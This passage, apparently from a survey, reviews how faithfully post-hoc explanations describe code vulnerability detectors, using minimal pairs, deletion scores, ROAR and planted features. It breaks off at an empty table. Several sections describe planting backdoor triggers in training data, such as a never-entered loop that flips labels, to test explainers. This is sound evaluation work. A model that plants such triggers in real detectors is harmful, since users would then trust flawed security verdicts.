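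Testing one property requires a minimal pair, two programs that differ only in a small edit chosen to test that property. A good detector should change its verdict when the edit changes whether the program is safe, and keep it when the edit doesn't change what the program does. A test needs both kinds of edit, because a detector that labels every program "safe" would pass any test that used only the second kind.

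Xu and colleagues propose automatically checking a model's explanation against the program. The check would first use post-hoc methods to link each part of the model's written justification to pieces of code. It would then express the model's reasoning as rules about those pieces, similar to the inference rules that define a programming language. Finally, it would compare these rules with the program's formal semantics, an exact account of what the program does, and report any discrepancy. In their example, the rule would be roughly "an `if` is present, so the upload is safe". Comparing it with the semantics would show that it is wrong, because a bad file can still reach `save` on one path.

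The second step is the weak one because someone has to choose the rule. A highlighted `if` fits both "an `if` is present" and "a bad file never reaches `save`". In the example, the model's wrong verdict shows, even without a heatmap, that it doesn't correctly understand the program's behaviour. On version A, where the verdict is right, someone would have to choose between the two rules, and the scores fit both.

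Xu and colleagues call a justification semantically faithful if it both reflects the system's internal process and agrees with the program, but these two requirements can conflict. For example, "Safe, because there is an `if`" would accurately describe how the keyword detector reached its answer but would be wrong about version B.

Another of their ideas comes closer to testing a property. During training, they would reward a model for giving consistent justifications for programs that behave alike, such as version C, which has no file check, and version B, whose check only logs a warning. The keyword detector gives these two versions different verdicts, so this comparison would catch it. They aren't strictly equivalent, since B writes to a log, but they save the same files.

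### What finer edits cost

Post-hoc explanation tools don't have to delete whole statements. Finer edits recover the property in the example above, and counterfactual search looks for such edits automatically. Suitable edits for `if` statements already exist. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a method for generating reasoning tests, negates the condition of an `if` that has no `else`, which turns A into a program like E and barely changes its length. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) negates the condition and also swaps the two branches, so the program behaves as before. A model that follows the program's meaning should respond to the first edit but not to the second.

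The reply is correct, but it relies on the person who designs the edits, rather than the explanation method, to think of the right property beforehand. If a model might combine several properties, each one can double the number of programs to test, up to 64 for the six listed above, though some combinations are impossible to write.

Each kind of flaw also needs its own edits. For *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) wrote separate detection rules and editing procedures for ten types of flaw in C and C++ code. When a buffer is too small, their tool VIPer removes the flaw by enlarging the buffer or copying less into it, and keeps the flaw by shrinking the buffer or copying more. They checked 363 of 6,525 files by hand. For unsafe functions that read input, they found no replacement with matching arguments, so they could not make edits that kept the flaw.

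It is also hard to be sure that a rewrite preserves a program's meaning, because no procedure can decide this for every program. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) rebuilt each rewritten project and ran its own tests. They also ran the original program on automatically generated data for 48 hours, replayed the inputs collected from that run on the rewritten version, and confirmed that a known attack still worked. They acknowledge that these checks don't guarantee equivalence. Running the models on a reduced set of tasks cost about $10,000.

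*Beyond True or False* (2026) avoided some of this difficulty by using the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of small artificial programs with known flaws. It applied 26 kinds of rewrite while keeping the lines that cause each flaw unchanged. According to the paper, automated edits to real projects might alter the flaw by accident because those projects have long chains of calls and build dependencies. The artificial programs make validation easier, but they are less realistic.

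### Vulnerable functions and their fixes

When a programmer fixes a flaw, the code before and after the fix forms a minimal pair. PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions, pairs many vulnerable functions with their fixed versions. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and does not flag the fixed one.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran this test on 68 language models. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, the seven models they accessed through companies' interfaces got 7% to 18% of pairs right. In 2024, GPT-4 got 12.9% right on PrimeVul. The table shows results for four of the models on 1,000 pairs from several sources, including 423 from PrimeVul.

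| Model | Both verdicts right | Both versions flagged | Both versions cleared | Both verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% |

A model that flagged functions at random with probability p would judge both versions correctly in a share p(1 − p) of pairs and both incorrectly in the same share. Cichoń and Dmitruk found no statistically significant difference between those two shares for 37 of the 68 models. They also found that 64 models gave both versions the same answer more often than expected by chance, and they conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdicts.

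The fix does affect the best models' answers in some pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the vulnerable and fixed versions the same verdict in four out of five pairs, but when its verdicts differed, it had them the right way round about nine times out of ten. Low scores also don't always prove that a model relies on a shortcut, because some functions are vulnerable only in the context of code that the model never received, and nobody measured how well people do on these pairs.

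Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activations. When vulnerable code and its fix were nearly equal in length, the median classifier ranked the vulnerable version higher 78% of the time. The written verdicts of six models, scored the same way on the full set, reached only 50% to 57%. When a fix removed code instead of adding it, the classifiers' score fell to 55%, so they seem to have learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add. The models' activations evidently contain some information about the fix, but Cichoń and Dmitruk did not test whether the models use it.

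Training on vulnerability data can leave detectors unable to recognise that a flaw has been fixed. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to tell vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones. The models wrongly flagged 22% to 30% of the safe functions in new data of the same kind, but 94% to 95% of fixed versions of vulnerable functions. They had learned to recognise the sort of function in which flaws occur, so a heatmap could faithfully highlight the code around a flaw even if the flaw itself made no difference to the prediction.

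When Huang and colleagues trained the models to write out their reasoning first, the false alarm rate on fixed functions fell to between 40% and 65%. Most of this drop came from the models flagging fewer functions overall, so they also caught far fewer real flaws. They flagged vulnerable versions 2 to 3 percentage points more often than fixed ones without written reasoning, and 3 to 6 points more often with it.

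### When the relevant property is length

The pair tests show that many verdicts don't depend on the fix, but they don't identify what the models rely on instead. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies one such property. Its example is a function that reads ZIP files in the operating system SerenityOS. The vulnerable version doesn't check the lengths of certain fields, so it can read past the end of a buffer. The fix adds the missing checks, yet a detector built on CodeBERT gave the fixed version a higher probability of being vulnerable and raised an alarm only for that version.

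They then left the flaw in place and inserted wordless comments at the same location, with as many tokens as the fix had added. The probability again rose above the alarm threshold. In this detector, at least part of the effect of the new checks came from their length.

A heatmap of the fixed function could faithfully shade the new checks as evidence for "vulnerable", because removing them lowers the predicted probability of that label. But a programmer would probably conclude that the detector had found a mistake in the checks and might waste time looking for it.

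Bian and colleagues repeated the test with four detectors on 133 pairs in which the fix had made the function longer. Before any edits, the detectors gave the vulnerable version the higher probability of being vulnerable in only 12% to 28% of pairs. The researchers then added comments from unrelated functions to the vulnerable versions until the original length difference was reversed. The share rose to between 59% and 91%. When they added the same comments to both versions, which preserved the length difference, the share stayed below 50%. The content of the comments alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

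The detectors could learn this shortcut from PrimeVul's training data, where 0.27% of the shortest functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest. Fixes usually add code, so a detector that rates longer functions as more likely to be vulnerable ranks many pairs in the wrong order. Bian and colleagues trained a detector to avoid relying on length, and it ranked 59.4% of PrimeVul's test pairs correctly. Length was therefore a large part of the problem, but removing its influence did not produce a detector that reliably recognises fixes.

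### Edits that keep or remove the flaw

Natural fixes often change several things at once, so researchers also write their own minimal pairs. Das and colleagues used VIPer's edits to test five detectors trained on SARD, a public collection of mostly small test programs. Edits that kept the flaw changed the verdict in only about 2% of cases, but about 84% of the edits that removed the flaw also left the verdict at "vulnerable". LineVul, the detector that ranks lines by attention, never changed its verdict after either kind of edit, so a test that used only flaw-preserving edits would have given it a perfect score for robustness.

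They also tested something close to the imaginary keyword detector. At the start of every function they inserted `if(0==1) return;`, which has no effect because 0 never equals 1. The share of vulnerable functions that the detector DeepWukong caught fell by 29%. Inserting an empty print statement instead lowered it by less than 1%, so an extra line alone doesn't explain the drop. DeepWukong apparently relied on the presence of a branch that might leave the function, whether or not the program could take it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the `if` from that of the `return`, since the inserted line contains both.

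Das and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned this habit from their training data. In 326 SARD files, the fix for a flaw includes an impossible condition such as `if(5!=5)`, so the detectors may have learned to treat such a condition as a sign of safe code. This explanation is plausible for DeepWukong, but ReVeal lost 21% with the impossible condition and 18% with the print statement, and the results were similar on code from two real projects. ReVeal seems to be sensitive to almost any added statement. A heatmap might shade the same `if` for both detectors, and only the print statement would show that they treat it differently.

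In *SV-TrustEval-C*, Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) built sets of programs much like versions A to E by placing safe and unsafe code from the Juliet suite in a template with a blank condition. Depending on how they filled the blank, the program ran the safe code, ran the unsafe code, or skipped both and no longer did its job. The models had to say which of the three would happen. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was right 45% of the time and GPT-4-turbo 42%, while the other nine models scored 32% to 37%, about what guessing would give. With worked examples in the prompt, the two best scores rose to 63% and 52%.

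These results suggest that the models often failed to work out what a condition did to the rest of the program. But all the models are old, and the researchers limited each answer to 50 tokens, which left no room for step-by-step reasoning. In a simpler test, several models also labeled nearly every program vulnerable, so their low scores may reflect a tendency to give that answer rather than any particular reliance on the form of the code.

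### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Version D tests whether a model recognises a check in an unfamiliar form. Huang and colleagues edited their test functions in seven ways that preserved their meaning, including new names, extra spaces and code inside an `if (0)` block, which never runs. The F1 scores of models trained without written reasoning fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points. Models that wrote out their reasoning lost at most 1.1 points, but they started from lower scores. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), where models judged whether two programs were equivalent, flipping `if` conditions and swapping branches hurt performance slightly more than renaming variables.

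Current models are also sensitive to how code is written. Zhu and colleagues gave AI agents whole software projects and asked them to find an input that triggers a known vulnerability. They tested nine combinations of model and agent software, and rewrote the projects using 21 common ways of reorganising code. The rewriting lowered the average success rate from 32.8% to 19.1%. For GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex, the rate fell from 63.3% to 36.8%.

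Moving shared code into a helper function, which resembles the change from A to D, cut this agent's success rate to 33.3%. Adding dead code cut it to 46.7%, and removing comments cut it to 53.3%. In one real project, the only difference between two successive versions was that the later one moved a copying step into a helper. The agent found the vulnerability in the earlier version but followed false leads in the later one.

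The selection of tasks probably exaggerates the drop for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhu and colleagues used only tasks that this model had already solved in their original form, and versions chosen this way will tend to be easier for the model than rewrites of them. Still, even with four times the default budget, the agent remained 19.8 points less successful on the rewritten projects.

The agents did not necessarily rely on a shortcut. Finding a flaw across two files is harder than finding it in one, for people as well as models, and an agent that follows a program's meaning may still miss the flaw. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) adds that a model that handles rewrites well in one agent framework or codebase can be the most fragile in another, so a failure after a rewrite can't be attributed to the model alone. To tell whether an agent failed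 because the task was harder or because it relied on a shortcut, a researcher would also have to remove the flaw from the rewritten program and see whether the agent still reports it.

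## Tests of whether an explanation is faithful

Minimal pairs show what a model relies on, but someone has to write them. Researchers who compare explanation methods usually use an easier test, in which they remove the code that a method ranked highest, run the model again and measure how far the output falls.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let f(x) be the model's output for a program x, and let r be the tokens that an explanation ranks highest. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, define two widely used scores as follows:

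comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

If the model relied on the top tokens, removing them should lower its output a lot, and keeping only them should lower it only a little. A good explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Suppose a detector gives a function a 0.90 probability of being vulnerable. Removing the five highest-ranked tokens lowers the probability to 0.40, and keeping only those five gives 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. *B-cos LM* (2025) reports negative sufficiency for its explanations of text classifiers, where the top tokens alone made the model more confident than the full text did.

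A comprehensiveness of 0.50 is hard to interpret without a control. The usual control is to remove five random tokens, repeat this several times and average the results. If the probability falls only to 0.88 on average, the tokens in the explanation matter far more than most. If it falls to 0.45, removing the explanation's tokens lowers the probability by only 0.05 more than removing random ones, and the detector may simply be sensitive to missing code.

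The scores also depend on how many tokens an explanation marks. For example, an explanation that marks the whole program gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0. Zaman and Belinkov therefore average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

Papers on graph-based detectors often call these scores Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, and some count changed labels instead of changes in probability. Security researchers use descriptive accuracy, which is the model's output after the removal. It is 0.40 in the example, and lower is better.

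Together, the two scores can separate models that share a heatmap. Shapley values gave identical heatmaps for the crude detector, which warns about either `strcpy` or a fixed-size buffer, and the sensible one, which warns only when both are present. If an explanation marks only `strcpy`, both scores are 0 for the crude detector and 1 for the sensible one.

### Why the scores can mislead on code

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, trained a vulnerability detector on the VulDeePecker dataset. For one short snippet that calls `strncpy`, the detector predicted "vulnerable" with 100% probability. Removing the top fifth of words as ranked by plain gradients lowered this probability by 72.33 percentage points, and removing the top fifth as ranked by integrated gradients lowered it by 72.39 points. Removing a random fifth lowered it more, by 88.13 points.

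One snippet with one random choice is weak evidence, but He and colleagues found the same pattern in whole datasets and call it random dominance. The pattern was worst for images and milder for text and security tasks, though still visible for VulDeePecker.

Inputs with parts removed may be off-distribution. In a check on small photographs, a separate tool that recognises unusual inputs flagged 10% of the original pictures, 64% of those without their top-ranked parts, and 99.99% of those that kept only these parts on a black background. Sufficiency tests on code probably have the same problem, since five tokens from a 200-line function are even less like a program than the function without them.

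Tests that remove features are also biased when applied to vulnerability detectors. He et al. observed that removing features at random tends to push flagged samples towards the normal label, but does not make normal samples look suspicious. A comprehensiveness test may therefore pass almost any explanation of a "vulnerable" verdict and fail almost any explanation of a "safe" one.

The scores can even be raised on purpose. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly improved a text model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing its predictions or explanations on normal inputs. They exploited the fact that the kept tokens, the remaining text and a normal input are easy to tell apart, so a model can respond to each in whatever way improves the score.

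Comprehensiveness also favours explainers that delete tokens. When an explanation is a single token, its comprehensiveness equals that token's single-deletion score, so no other method can beat single deletion, even if the scores reflect only how the model handles broken code.

Zaman and Belinkov looked for this bias in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their alternative test uses only normal text. They gave a multilingual model the same sentences in English and in translation, matched the words, and measured how well the scores of matching words agreed. The correlation was 0.72 for the best method, a form of gradient times input, and 0.04 for LIME, yet the two methods had almost the same comprehensiveness, at 0.31 and 0.30.

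Across all methods, the standard deviation was 0.25 for the translation test but only 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. This difference is somewhat exaggerated, because the translation test measures a correlation while the other two measure a drop in probability, which has a different scale. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that noise from unnatural inputs hides the differences between methods and unfairly helps those that alter the input. The translation test also assumes that the model treats both languages alike. Its scores were lower for languages in which the model was less accurate, so some disagreement may come from the model and not the explanation.

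### Retraining on cut programs

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", makes the cut inputs familiar by training a new model on them:

1. Train a model and compute explanations for all training and test inputs.
2. Remove the same share of top-ranked tokens from every input, and put a neutral token in their place.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the cut training inputs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the cut test inputs.
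5. Repeat the procedure with random tokens and compare the results.

If the new model's accuracy falls further than it does when tokens are removed at random, the explanations found tokens that carry information about the label. The drop can't be explained by the model being unfamiliar with gaps in its input, because it was trained on inputs with those gaps.

He and colleagues point out the main weakness, which is that the new model may use weaker cues that remain in the code. A faithful heatmap for the imaginary detector that warns whenever a buffer has size 64 shades every `64`, so ROAR removes those numbers. The new detector might then learn to recognise `strcpy` and be just as accurate. The heatmap would score no better than a random one under ROAR, although it correctly showed what the original detector relied on.

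If the explanations mark different places in vulnerable and safe functions, a new model can also learn to predict the label from where the neutral tokens appear. ROAR is better suited to identifying which tokens in a dataset are informative than which tokens one trained model used. Wang and colleagues adapted ROAR for WheaCha's retraining check.

*Robin* (2023), an explainer for models that recognise a program's author or function, uses components called approximators to reduce the effect of unnatural inputs. This may improve the explanations, but a researcher still needs a separate test of whether they are faithful.

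### Randomising the model

Other tests use models for which researchers already know something about the right explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input. A heatmap that describes what a model has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

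Plain gradients changed when the weights were randomized, but Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, gave nearly the same heatmaps even when all the weights were random. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without any access to the classifier. The equivalent for code would be a heatmap that, like a syntax highlighter, shaded the same keywords for every model.

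For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the correlation between old and new scores fell to about zero almost at once, but mainly because the signs changed. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, the scores remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply by the input, so the scores retain some of its structure. A code tool that adds up absolute scores would discard the signs, and with them most of the change.

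In a second test, they trained a model on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a model trained on the correct labels. The gradients again changed substantially, but integrated gradients still showed enough of the input's structure to mislead an analyst.

A faithful explainer can still produce a high correlation between heatmaps from before and after randomisation. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomised only the last layer of a network and found correlations of 0.11 for SHAP, 0.30 for gradients and integrated gradients, and 0.49 for single deletion. Single deletion does depend on the network, because its scores are the network's responses. The lower layers kept their learned weights and probably still reacted to the same parts of the input, in which case similar heatmaps were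 correct for both networks.

Passing the test proves little either, since an explainer that returned random numbers would pass. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of such tests, calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient. It also describes the white-box check, which applies an explainer to a model simple enough for people to read. The calculations for the crude and sensible detectors are a small example of this.

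### Planting a feature that decides the label

A planted feature gives a more specific answer to compare an explanation with. One could add an unused variable, randomly named `tag0` or `tag1`, to some training functions and label those functions safe or vulnerable according to the name. If swapping `tag0` for `tag1` in new functions then changes the detector's prediction, the detector relies on the name. A faithful explanation must rank the name first, even though it has nothing to do with security.

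In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran such tests on models that classify film reviews and online comments. They copied some of the texts, inserted special tokens into the copies and set the labels to match. Adding these copies made the training data 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, the token affected the label only if a second token was present, and in a third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

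To confirm that the models used the planted tokens, researchers tested the models on texts whose labels depended only on those tokens. The models were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for models without the special training. Results were similar when the planted token contradicted the text's original label.

The table gives each method's precision on BERT, a text transformer with the same design as CodeBERT. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one or two depending on the shortcut. The ranges cover three datasets.

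| Method | One token | Token that needs a second | Order of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.27–0.47 | 0.14–0.27 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

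The simplest method performed best only on this model, and only when Bastings and colleagues reduced each gradient to its length. When they averaged the gradient's components, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. On a recurrent network, gradient times input found the single token every time, while the gradient's length found it in only 37% of the online comments. A result for one kind of model therefore doesn't carry over to another, and may not carry over from text to code.

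When the order of two planted tokens determines the label, an explanation that ranks both at the top has perfect precision, but a reader can't learn from it that the order matters.

Planted tokens are easier to find than most real shortcuts, because they never occur in the original data and predict the label perfectly. A method that misses them is a poor choice for an audit, but passing this test doesn't guarantee that a method will find subtler cues. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) recommends the test as a "dry run" before explaining the actual model.

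An explanation that shows the planted feature may still not help users. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers trained an image classifier to rely on backgrounds. Heatmaps showed this reliance, but people who saw them did not convincingly reject the model.

### Trend tests and a planted loop

To plant a feature in code, He et al. added a loop that the program never enters to some vulnerable samples in VulDeePecker, labelled these samples safe, and made them 1% of the training data. The resulting detector labelled 98.5% of test samples with the loop as safe. It still classified normal samples with 95.9% accuracy.

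Instead of checking one heatmap, they checked whether explanations follow a known trend. They used three tests:

- **Evolving model with backdoor.** Save copies of the model while it learns the planted feature. For each copy, record the probability of the planted label and the share of the feature that appears among the top-ranked tokens. The two should rise together.
- **Partial trigger.** Take the finished model and add 10% of the planted feature to an input, then more, up to 100%. The explanation should mark more of the feature as the probability of the planted label rises.
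- **Evolving model.** Save copies during normal training, with nothing planted. The explanations should change a lot while the model's error is changing quickly, and settle when it settles.

Each test gives a correlation between the two trends, with 1 as the best result. On VulDeePecker, integrated gradients had the highest average over the three tests, at 0.45. A variant that also averages over noisy copies of the input came second, at 0.30. He and colleagues call a correlation above 0.3 small and one above 0.5 moderate. Integrated gradients reached 0.82 on film reviews, so even the best of the ten explainers was much less reliable on code.

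The averages don't show that some tests are more convincing than others. The first test is the most convincing because the samples with the loop resemble ones in the training data and researchers know what the model is learning. The partial-trigger test is weaker for code, since a tenth of a loop is unlikely to be valid code. In the test without a planted feature, an explanation can do well if it stops changing at the right time, regardless of what it marks.

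He and colleagues also show a correctly flagged snippet in which integrated gradients mark the copying function `wcscpy` and its variables, while a form of SHAP marks a type name and a bracket. The first explanation is more useful, as they say, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Judging faithfulness depends on the trend tests, because the detector could have recognised this snippet by its type name.

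### Planting a feature that does nothing

Vitale and colleagues reversed the test for FeatureSHAP, their scoring method for models that write or summarise code. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into each input, such as one about zebras navigating caves. They kept a case only if the model's output stayed exactly the same, and measured what share of the total score FeatureSHAP gave to the inserted sentence.

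The average share was between 0.010 and 0.049 across four models and two tasks, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random scores. The share was 0 in at least half the cases. In a harder version, which inserted a piece of another task's input instead of nonsense, the averages were between 0.009 and 0.035.

These figures are good, but the test suits FeatureSHAP unusually well. The method scores each part of the input by how much the output changes without it, and Vitale and colleagues kept only cases in which removing the sentence from the full input did not change the output. A method that measured only that removal would give the sentence a score of exactly 0 every time. FeatureSHAP also considers inputs with other parts missing, where the sentence might have an effect, so the choice of cases favors a low score but doesn't guarantee one.

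In the harder version, Vitale and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-5-mini, to guess the scores from the input and output alone. It gave the irrelevant piece an average score of 0.014 to 0.031, about the same as FeatureSHAP, although FeatureSHAP did better in most statistical comparisons. GPT-5-mini had no access to the model it was explaining, so it must have relied on what looked relevant. A method can therefore do well on this test by being plausible, and the test doesn't check how it ranks the parts that did matter.

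### Seven explainers on four code models

In June 2026, Roy, Roy and Roy presented a larger comparison on code in *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?* They tested six established explainers and their own method, CoScoreX, on four transformer models. CoScoreX scores tokens using similar code and examples with the opposite label.

The evaluation of CoScoreX measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and used statistical tests to check whether differences between methods were consistent. Its results were competitive and stable across models and tasks. It did particularly well on sufficiency, meaning it often found a small set of tokens that kept the output high.

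Roy and colleagues list the limited scope of masking-based scores among their study's weaknesses, along with similar datasets and CoScoreX's dependence on embeddings. The limited scope matters most for faithfulness, because statistical tests can show that one method reliably scores better, but not that the scores measure what a model relies on in normal programs. If a model responds to a few isolated tokens in a way it never would to a complete function, all seven explainers can look better or worse than they are. Testing the explainers on a feature planted in the same four models would be a useful second check.

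### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposed a stricter definition in August 2026. It calls an explanation faithful with respect to a chosen set of interventions, such as replacing a token with a mask, if it meets two conditions:

1. **Agreement.** The scores predict the effect of each intervention. If Δ is the actual change in the output and Δ̂ the change predicted from the scores alone, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is the error one is willing to accept.
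2. **Validity.** The model's training prepared it for the altered inputs.

The paper argues that, by this standard, ordinary training does not guarantee that post-hoc explanations are faithful. Gradient scores may fail on agreement, and deletion scores usually fail on validity. Masking is a valid intervention for the paper's own model because that model was trained on masked text.

The experiments by Bastings and colleagues give validity some support, because LIME generally found planted tokens more often when its replacement token was one BERT had seen in training for the task. That training included a token for unknown words but not the mask token. In one case, LIME's precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token, but in the others the difference was at most 0.08.

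Agreement is hard for any heatmap to achieve. For both the crude and the sensible detector, integrated gradients and Shapley values mispredict the effect of removing one cue by 0.5. If ξ is 0 and the interventions include removing any group of tokens, Ancona and colleagues' proof applies, so only a model that adds up separate contributions can have a faithful heatmap. A larger ξ makes the condition achievable and makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg called for.

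An explanation can also agree with the model too easily when the set of interventions is narrow. If the set contains only deletions of single statements from the upload function, the single-deletion method predicts every result exactly for both the keyword detector and the behaviour detector. A heatmap of whole statements cannot be used to predict the effects of the smaller edits that would distinguish the two detectors.

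Validity is too strict if it requires the model to have trained on the altered program itself. That would rule out most minimal pairs, including the upload function with an inverted condition. Requiring a familiar kind of program is more reasonable, and the inverted version meets that requirement because it is an ordinary Python function. Users of closed models would still struggle to check this, since they don't know what the training data contained.

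Unfamiliar inputs can be informative because an attacker may submit code unlike anything in a detector's training data, and an auditor needs to know how the detector responds. It therefore makes sense to require that an explanation's predictions match the model's behavior on edited code, and to use the validity of that code to decide how far the result extends. Failing to predict the effect of a missing bracket is weak evidence about an explanation's accuracy on working programs, but a failure after an edit that leaves an ordinary program shows that the explanation is wrong about something the model does in normal use.

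## Explanations of vulnerability detectors compared with the vulnerable lines

Many vulnerability datasets record which lines contain the flaw, so researchers can compare an explanation with those lines instead of editing programs. *UntrustVul* gives an example of a mismatch. A C function opens a file on line 7 without checking whether the file name is a link to another file. LineVul, the detector that ranks lines by their summed attention weights, correctly labelled the function vulnerable with nearly 100% confidence. But line 7 received only 8% of the total score, while line 5 received 27%, line 8 19% and line 4 18%.

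Lines 4 and 5 contain a long call that logs an error message, on a different branch from line 7. Line 8 runs only after line 7 has opened the file. A developer who followed these scores might suspect the variable `data`, which is unrelated to the flaw, and write a patch that leaves the function vulnerable.

Another detector, SVulD, labelled the same function vulnerable with 94% confidence and gave line 7 the highest score, 32%. Its heatmap is more useful to a developer but not necessarily more faithful, since both heatmaps come from attention weights and either could misrepresent what its detector relied on.

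### Confidence and overlap

A developer might hope that a confident detector also highlights the right lines. *UntrustVul* tested this with four detectors on BigVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions from open-source projects. For each correct alert, it measured

overlap = |E ∩ G| / |E ∪ G|

where E is the set of highlighted lines and G the set of recorded vulnerable lines. An explanation that highlights three lines, including the only vulnerable one, has an overlap of 1/3. The rank correlation between confidence and overlap was 0.11 for SVulD and between −0.19 and −0.14 for the other three detectors, including LineVul. Confidence therefore says little about whether the highlighted lines are the right ones, and for most of these detectors the confident alerts were slightly worse.

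The tool presented in the paper tries to filter out misleading alerts without knowing where the flaw is. Three classifiers, trained on about 26,000 lines from past vulnerabilities and on harmless lines, vote on whether each highlighted line looks suspicious on its own. The tool then traces data and control dependences to find harmless-looking lines that lead to a suspicious one. Its score for an alert is

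T = Σ (s_i + s_j) / (1 + d_i)

where s_i is line i's share of the heatmap, s_j is the share of the nearest suspicious line it leads to, and d_i is the number of dependence steps between them. For a line that is itself suspicious, s_j and d_i are 0. Lines that lead to no suspicious line add nothing.

Suppose that only line 7 looks suspicious in LineVul's alert. It contributes its share of 0.08. Line 3, an `if` that decides whether the program reaches line 7, has a share of 0.06 and contributes (0.06 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.07. The total score is 0.15, which is low. SVulD gave line 7 a share of 0.32 and line 3 a share of 0.13, which would produce a score of about 0.55.

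*UntrustVul* evaluated the tool on 115,000 correct alerts from the four detectors and four datasets, and counted an alert as untrustworthy if its overlap was 0.5 or less. By this strict standard, 64% to 93% of the alerts were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and dataset. At those rates, a tool that labeled every alert untrustworthy would have an F1 score of 0.78 to 0.96, so the tool's score of 0.82 to 0.94 is less impressive than it looks.

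A better measure is the AUC, the probability that the tool ranks a random untrustworthy alert as less trustworthy than a random trustworthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the tool reached 0.70 to 0.88. The paper compares the tool with a rule that distrusts low-confidence alerts, and that rule's AUC was often about 0.3. But an AUC that far below 0.5 means the opposite rule would work fairly well. For the detector ReVeal on three of the datasets, distrusting the most confident alerts would have given an AUC of 0.68, close to the tool's 0.72.

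The tool also did much better than methods that edit the code. These methods rename variables or insert function calls that are common in code with the opposite label, and they flag an alert as untrustworthy if the edit makes it disappear. Their F1 scores were between 0.01 and 0.54. The comparison is unfair to them, because an alert that disappears when a variable is renamed did rely on that name, whichever lines the heatmap highlights. If the heatmap covers the flaw, the overlap standard counts flagging that alert as a mistake.

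*UntrustVul* acknowledges that it assesses plausibility, not faithfulness. Its filter takes about a second per function and could save developers time. But an auditor would want to look at the rejected alerts first, because some of their heatmaps may faithfully show that the model relies on a shortcut.

### Ten explainers and seven detectors

If an explanation's overlap with the vulnerable lines measured its faithfulness, explanations with high fidelity should also cover those lines well. Cheng and colleagues tested this with ten explainers and seven detectors, using only functions that the detectors had correctly flagged. For detectors that take tokens as input, the study's fidelity score is essentially comprehensiveness averaged over the functions.

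The comparison used two sets of lines, those that trigger a flaw and those that its fix changes. In one program from SARD, a collection of mostly small test programs, line 3 allocates a buffer of 50 bytes and line 9 triggers the flaw by copying 99 bytes out of it. The fix changes lines 3 to 5, which set up the buffer, and leaves line 9 alone. Because line 9 is the same in both versions, a detector that has learned to tell vulnerable programs from fixed ones can't do so from that line alone. A faithful explanation might well rank the fixing lines higher than the triggering line.

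Coverage is the share of the recorded tokens that appear among the highest-ranked ones. The table shows coverage by the top seven tokens for SySeVR, a detector based on a recurrent network. The last row shows what coverage would be if all seven tokens came from the fixing lines.

| Explainer | Fidelity, SARD | Coverage of fixing lines, SARD | Fidelity, BigVul | Coverage of fixing lines, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
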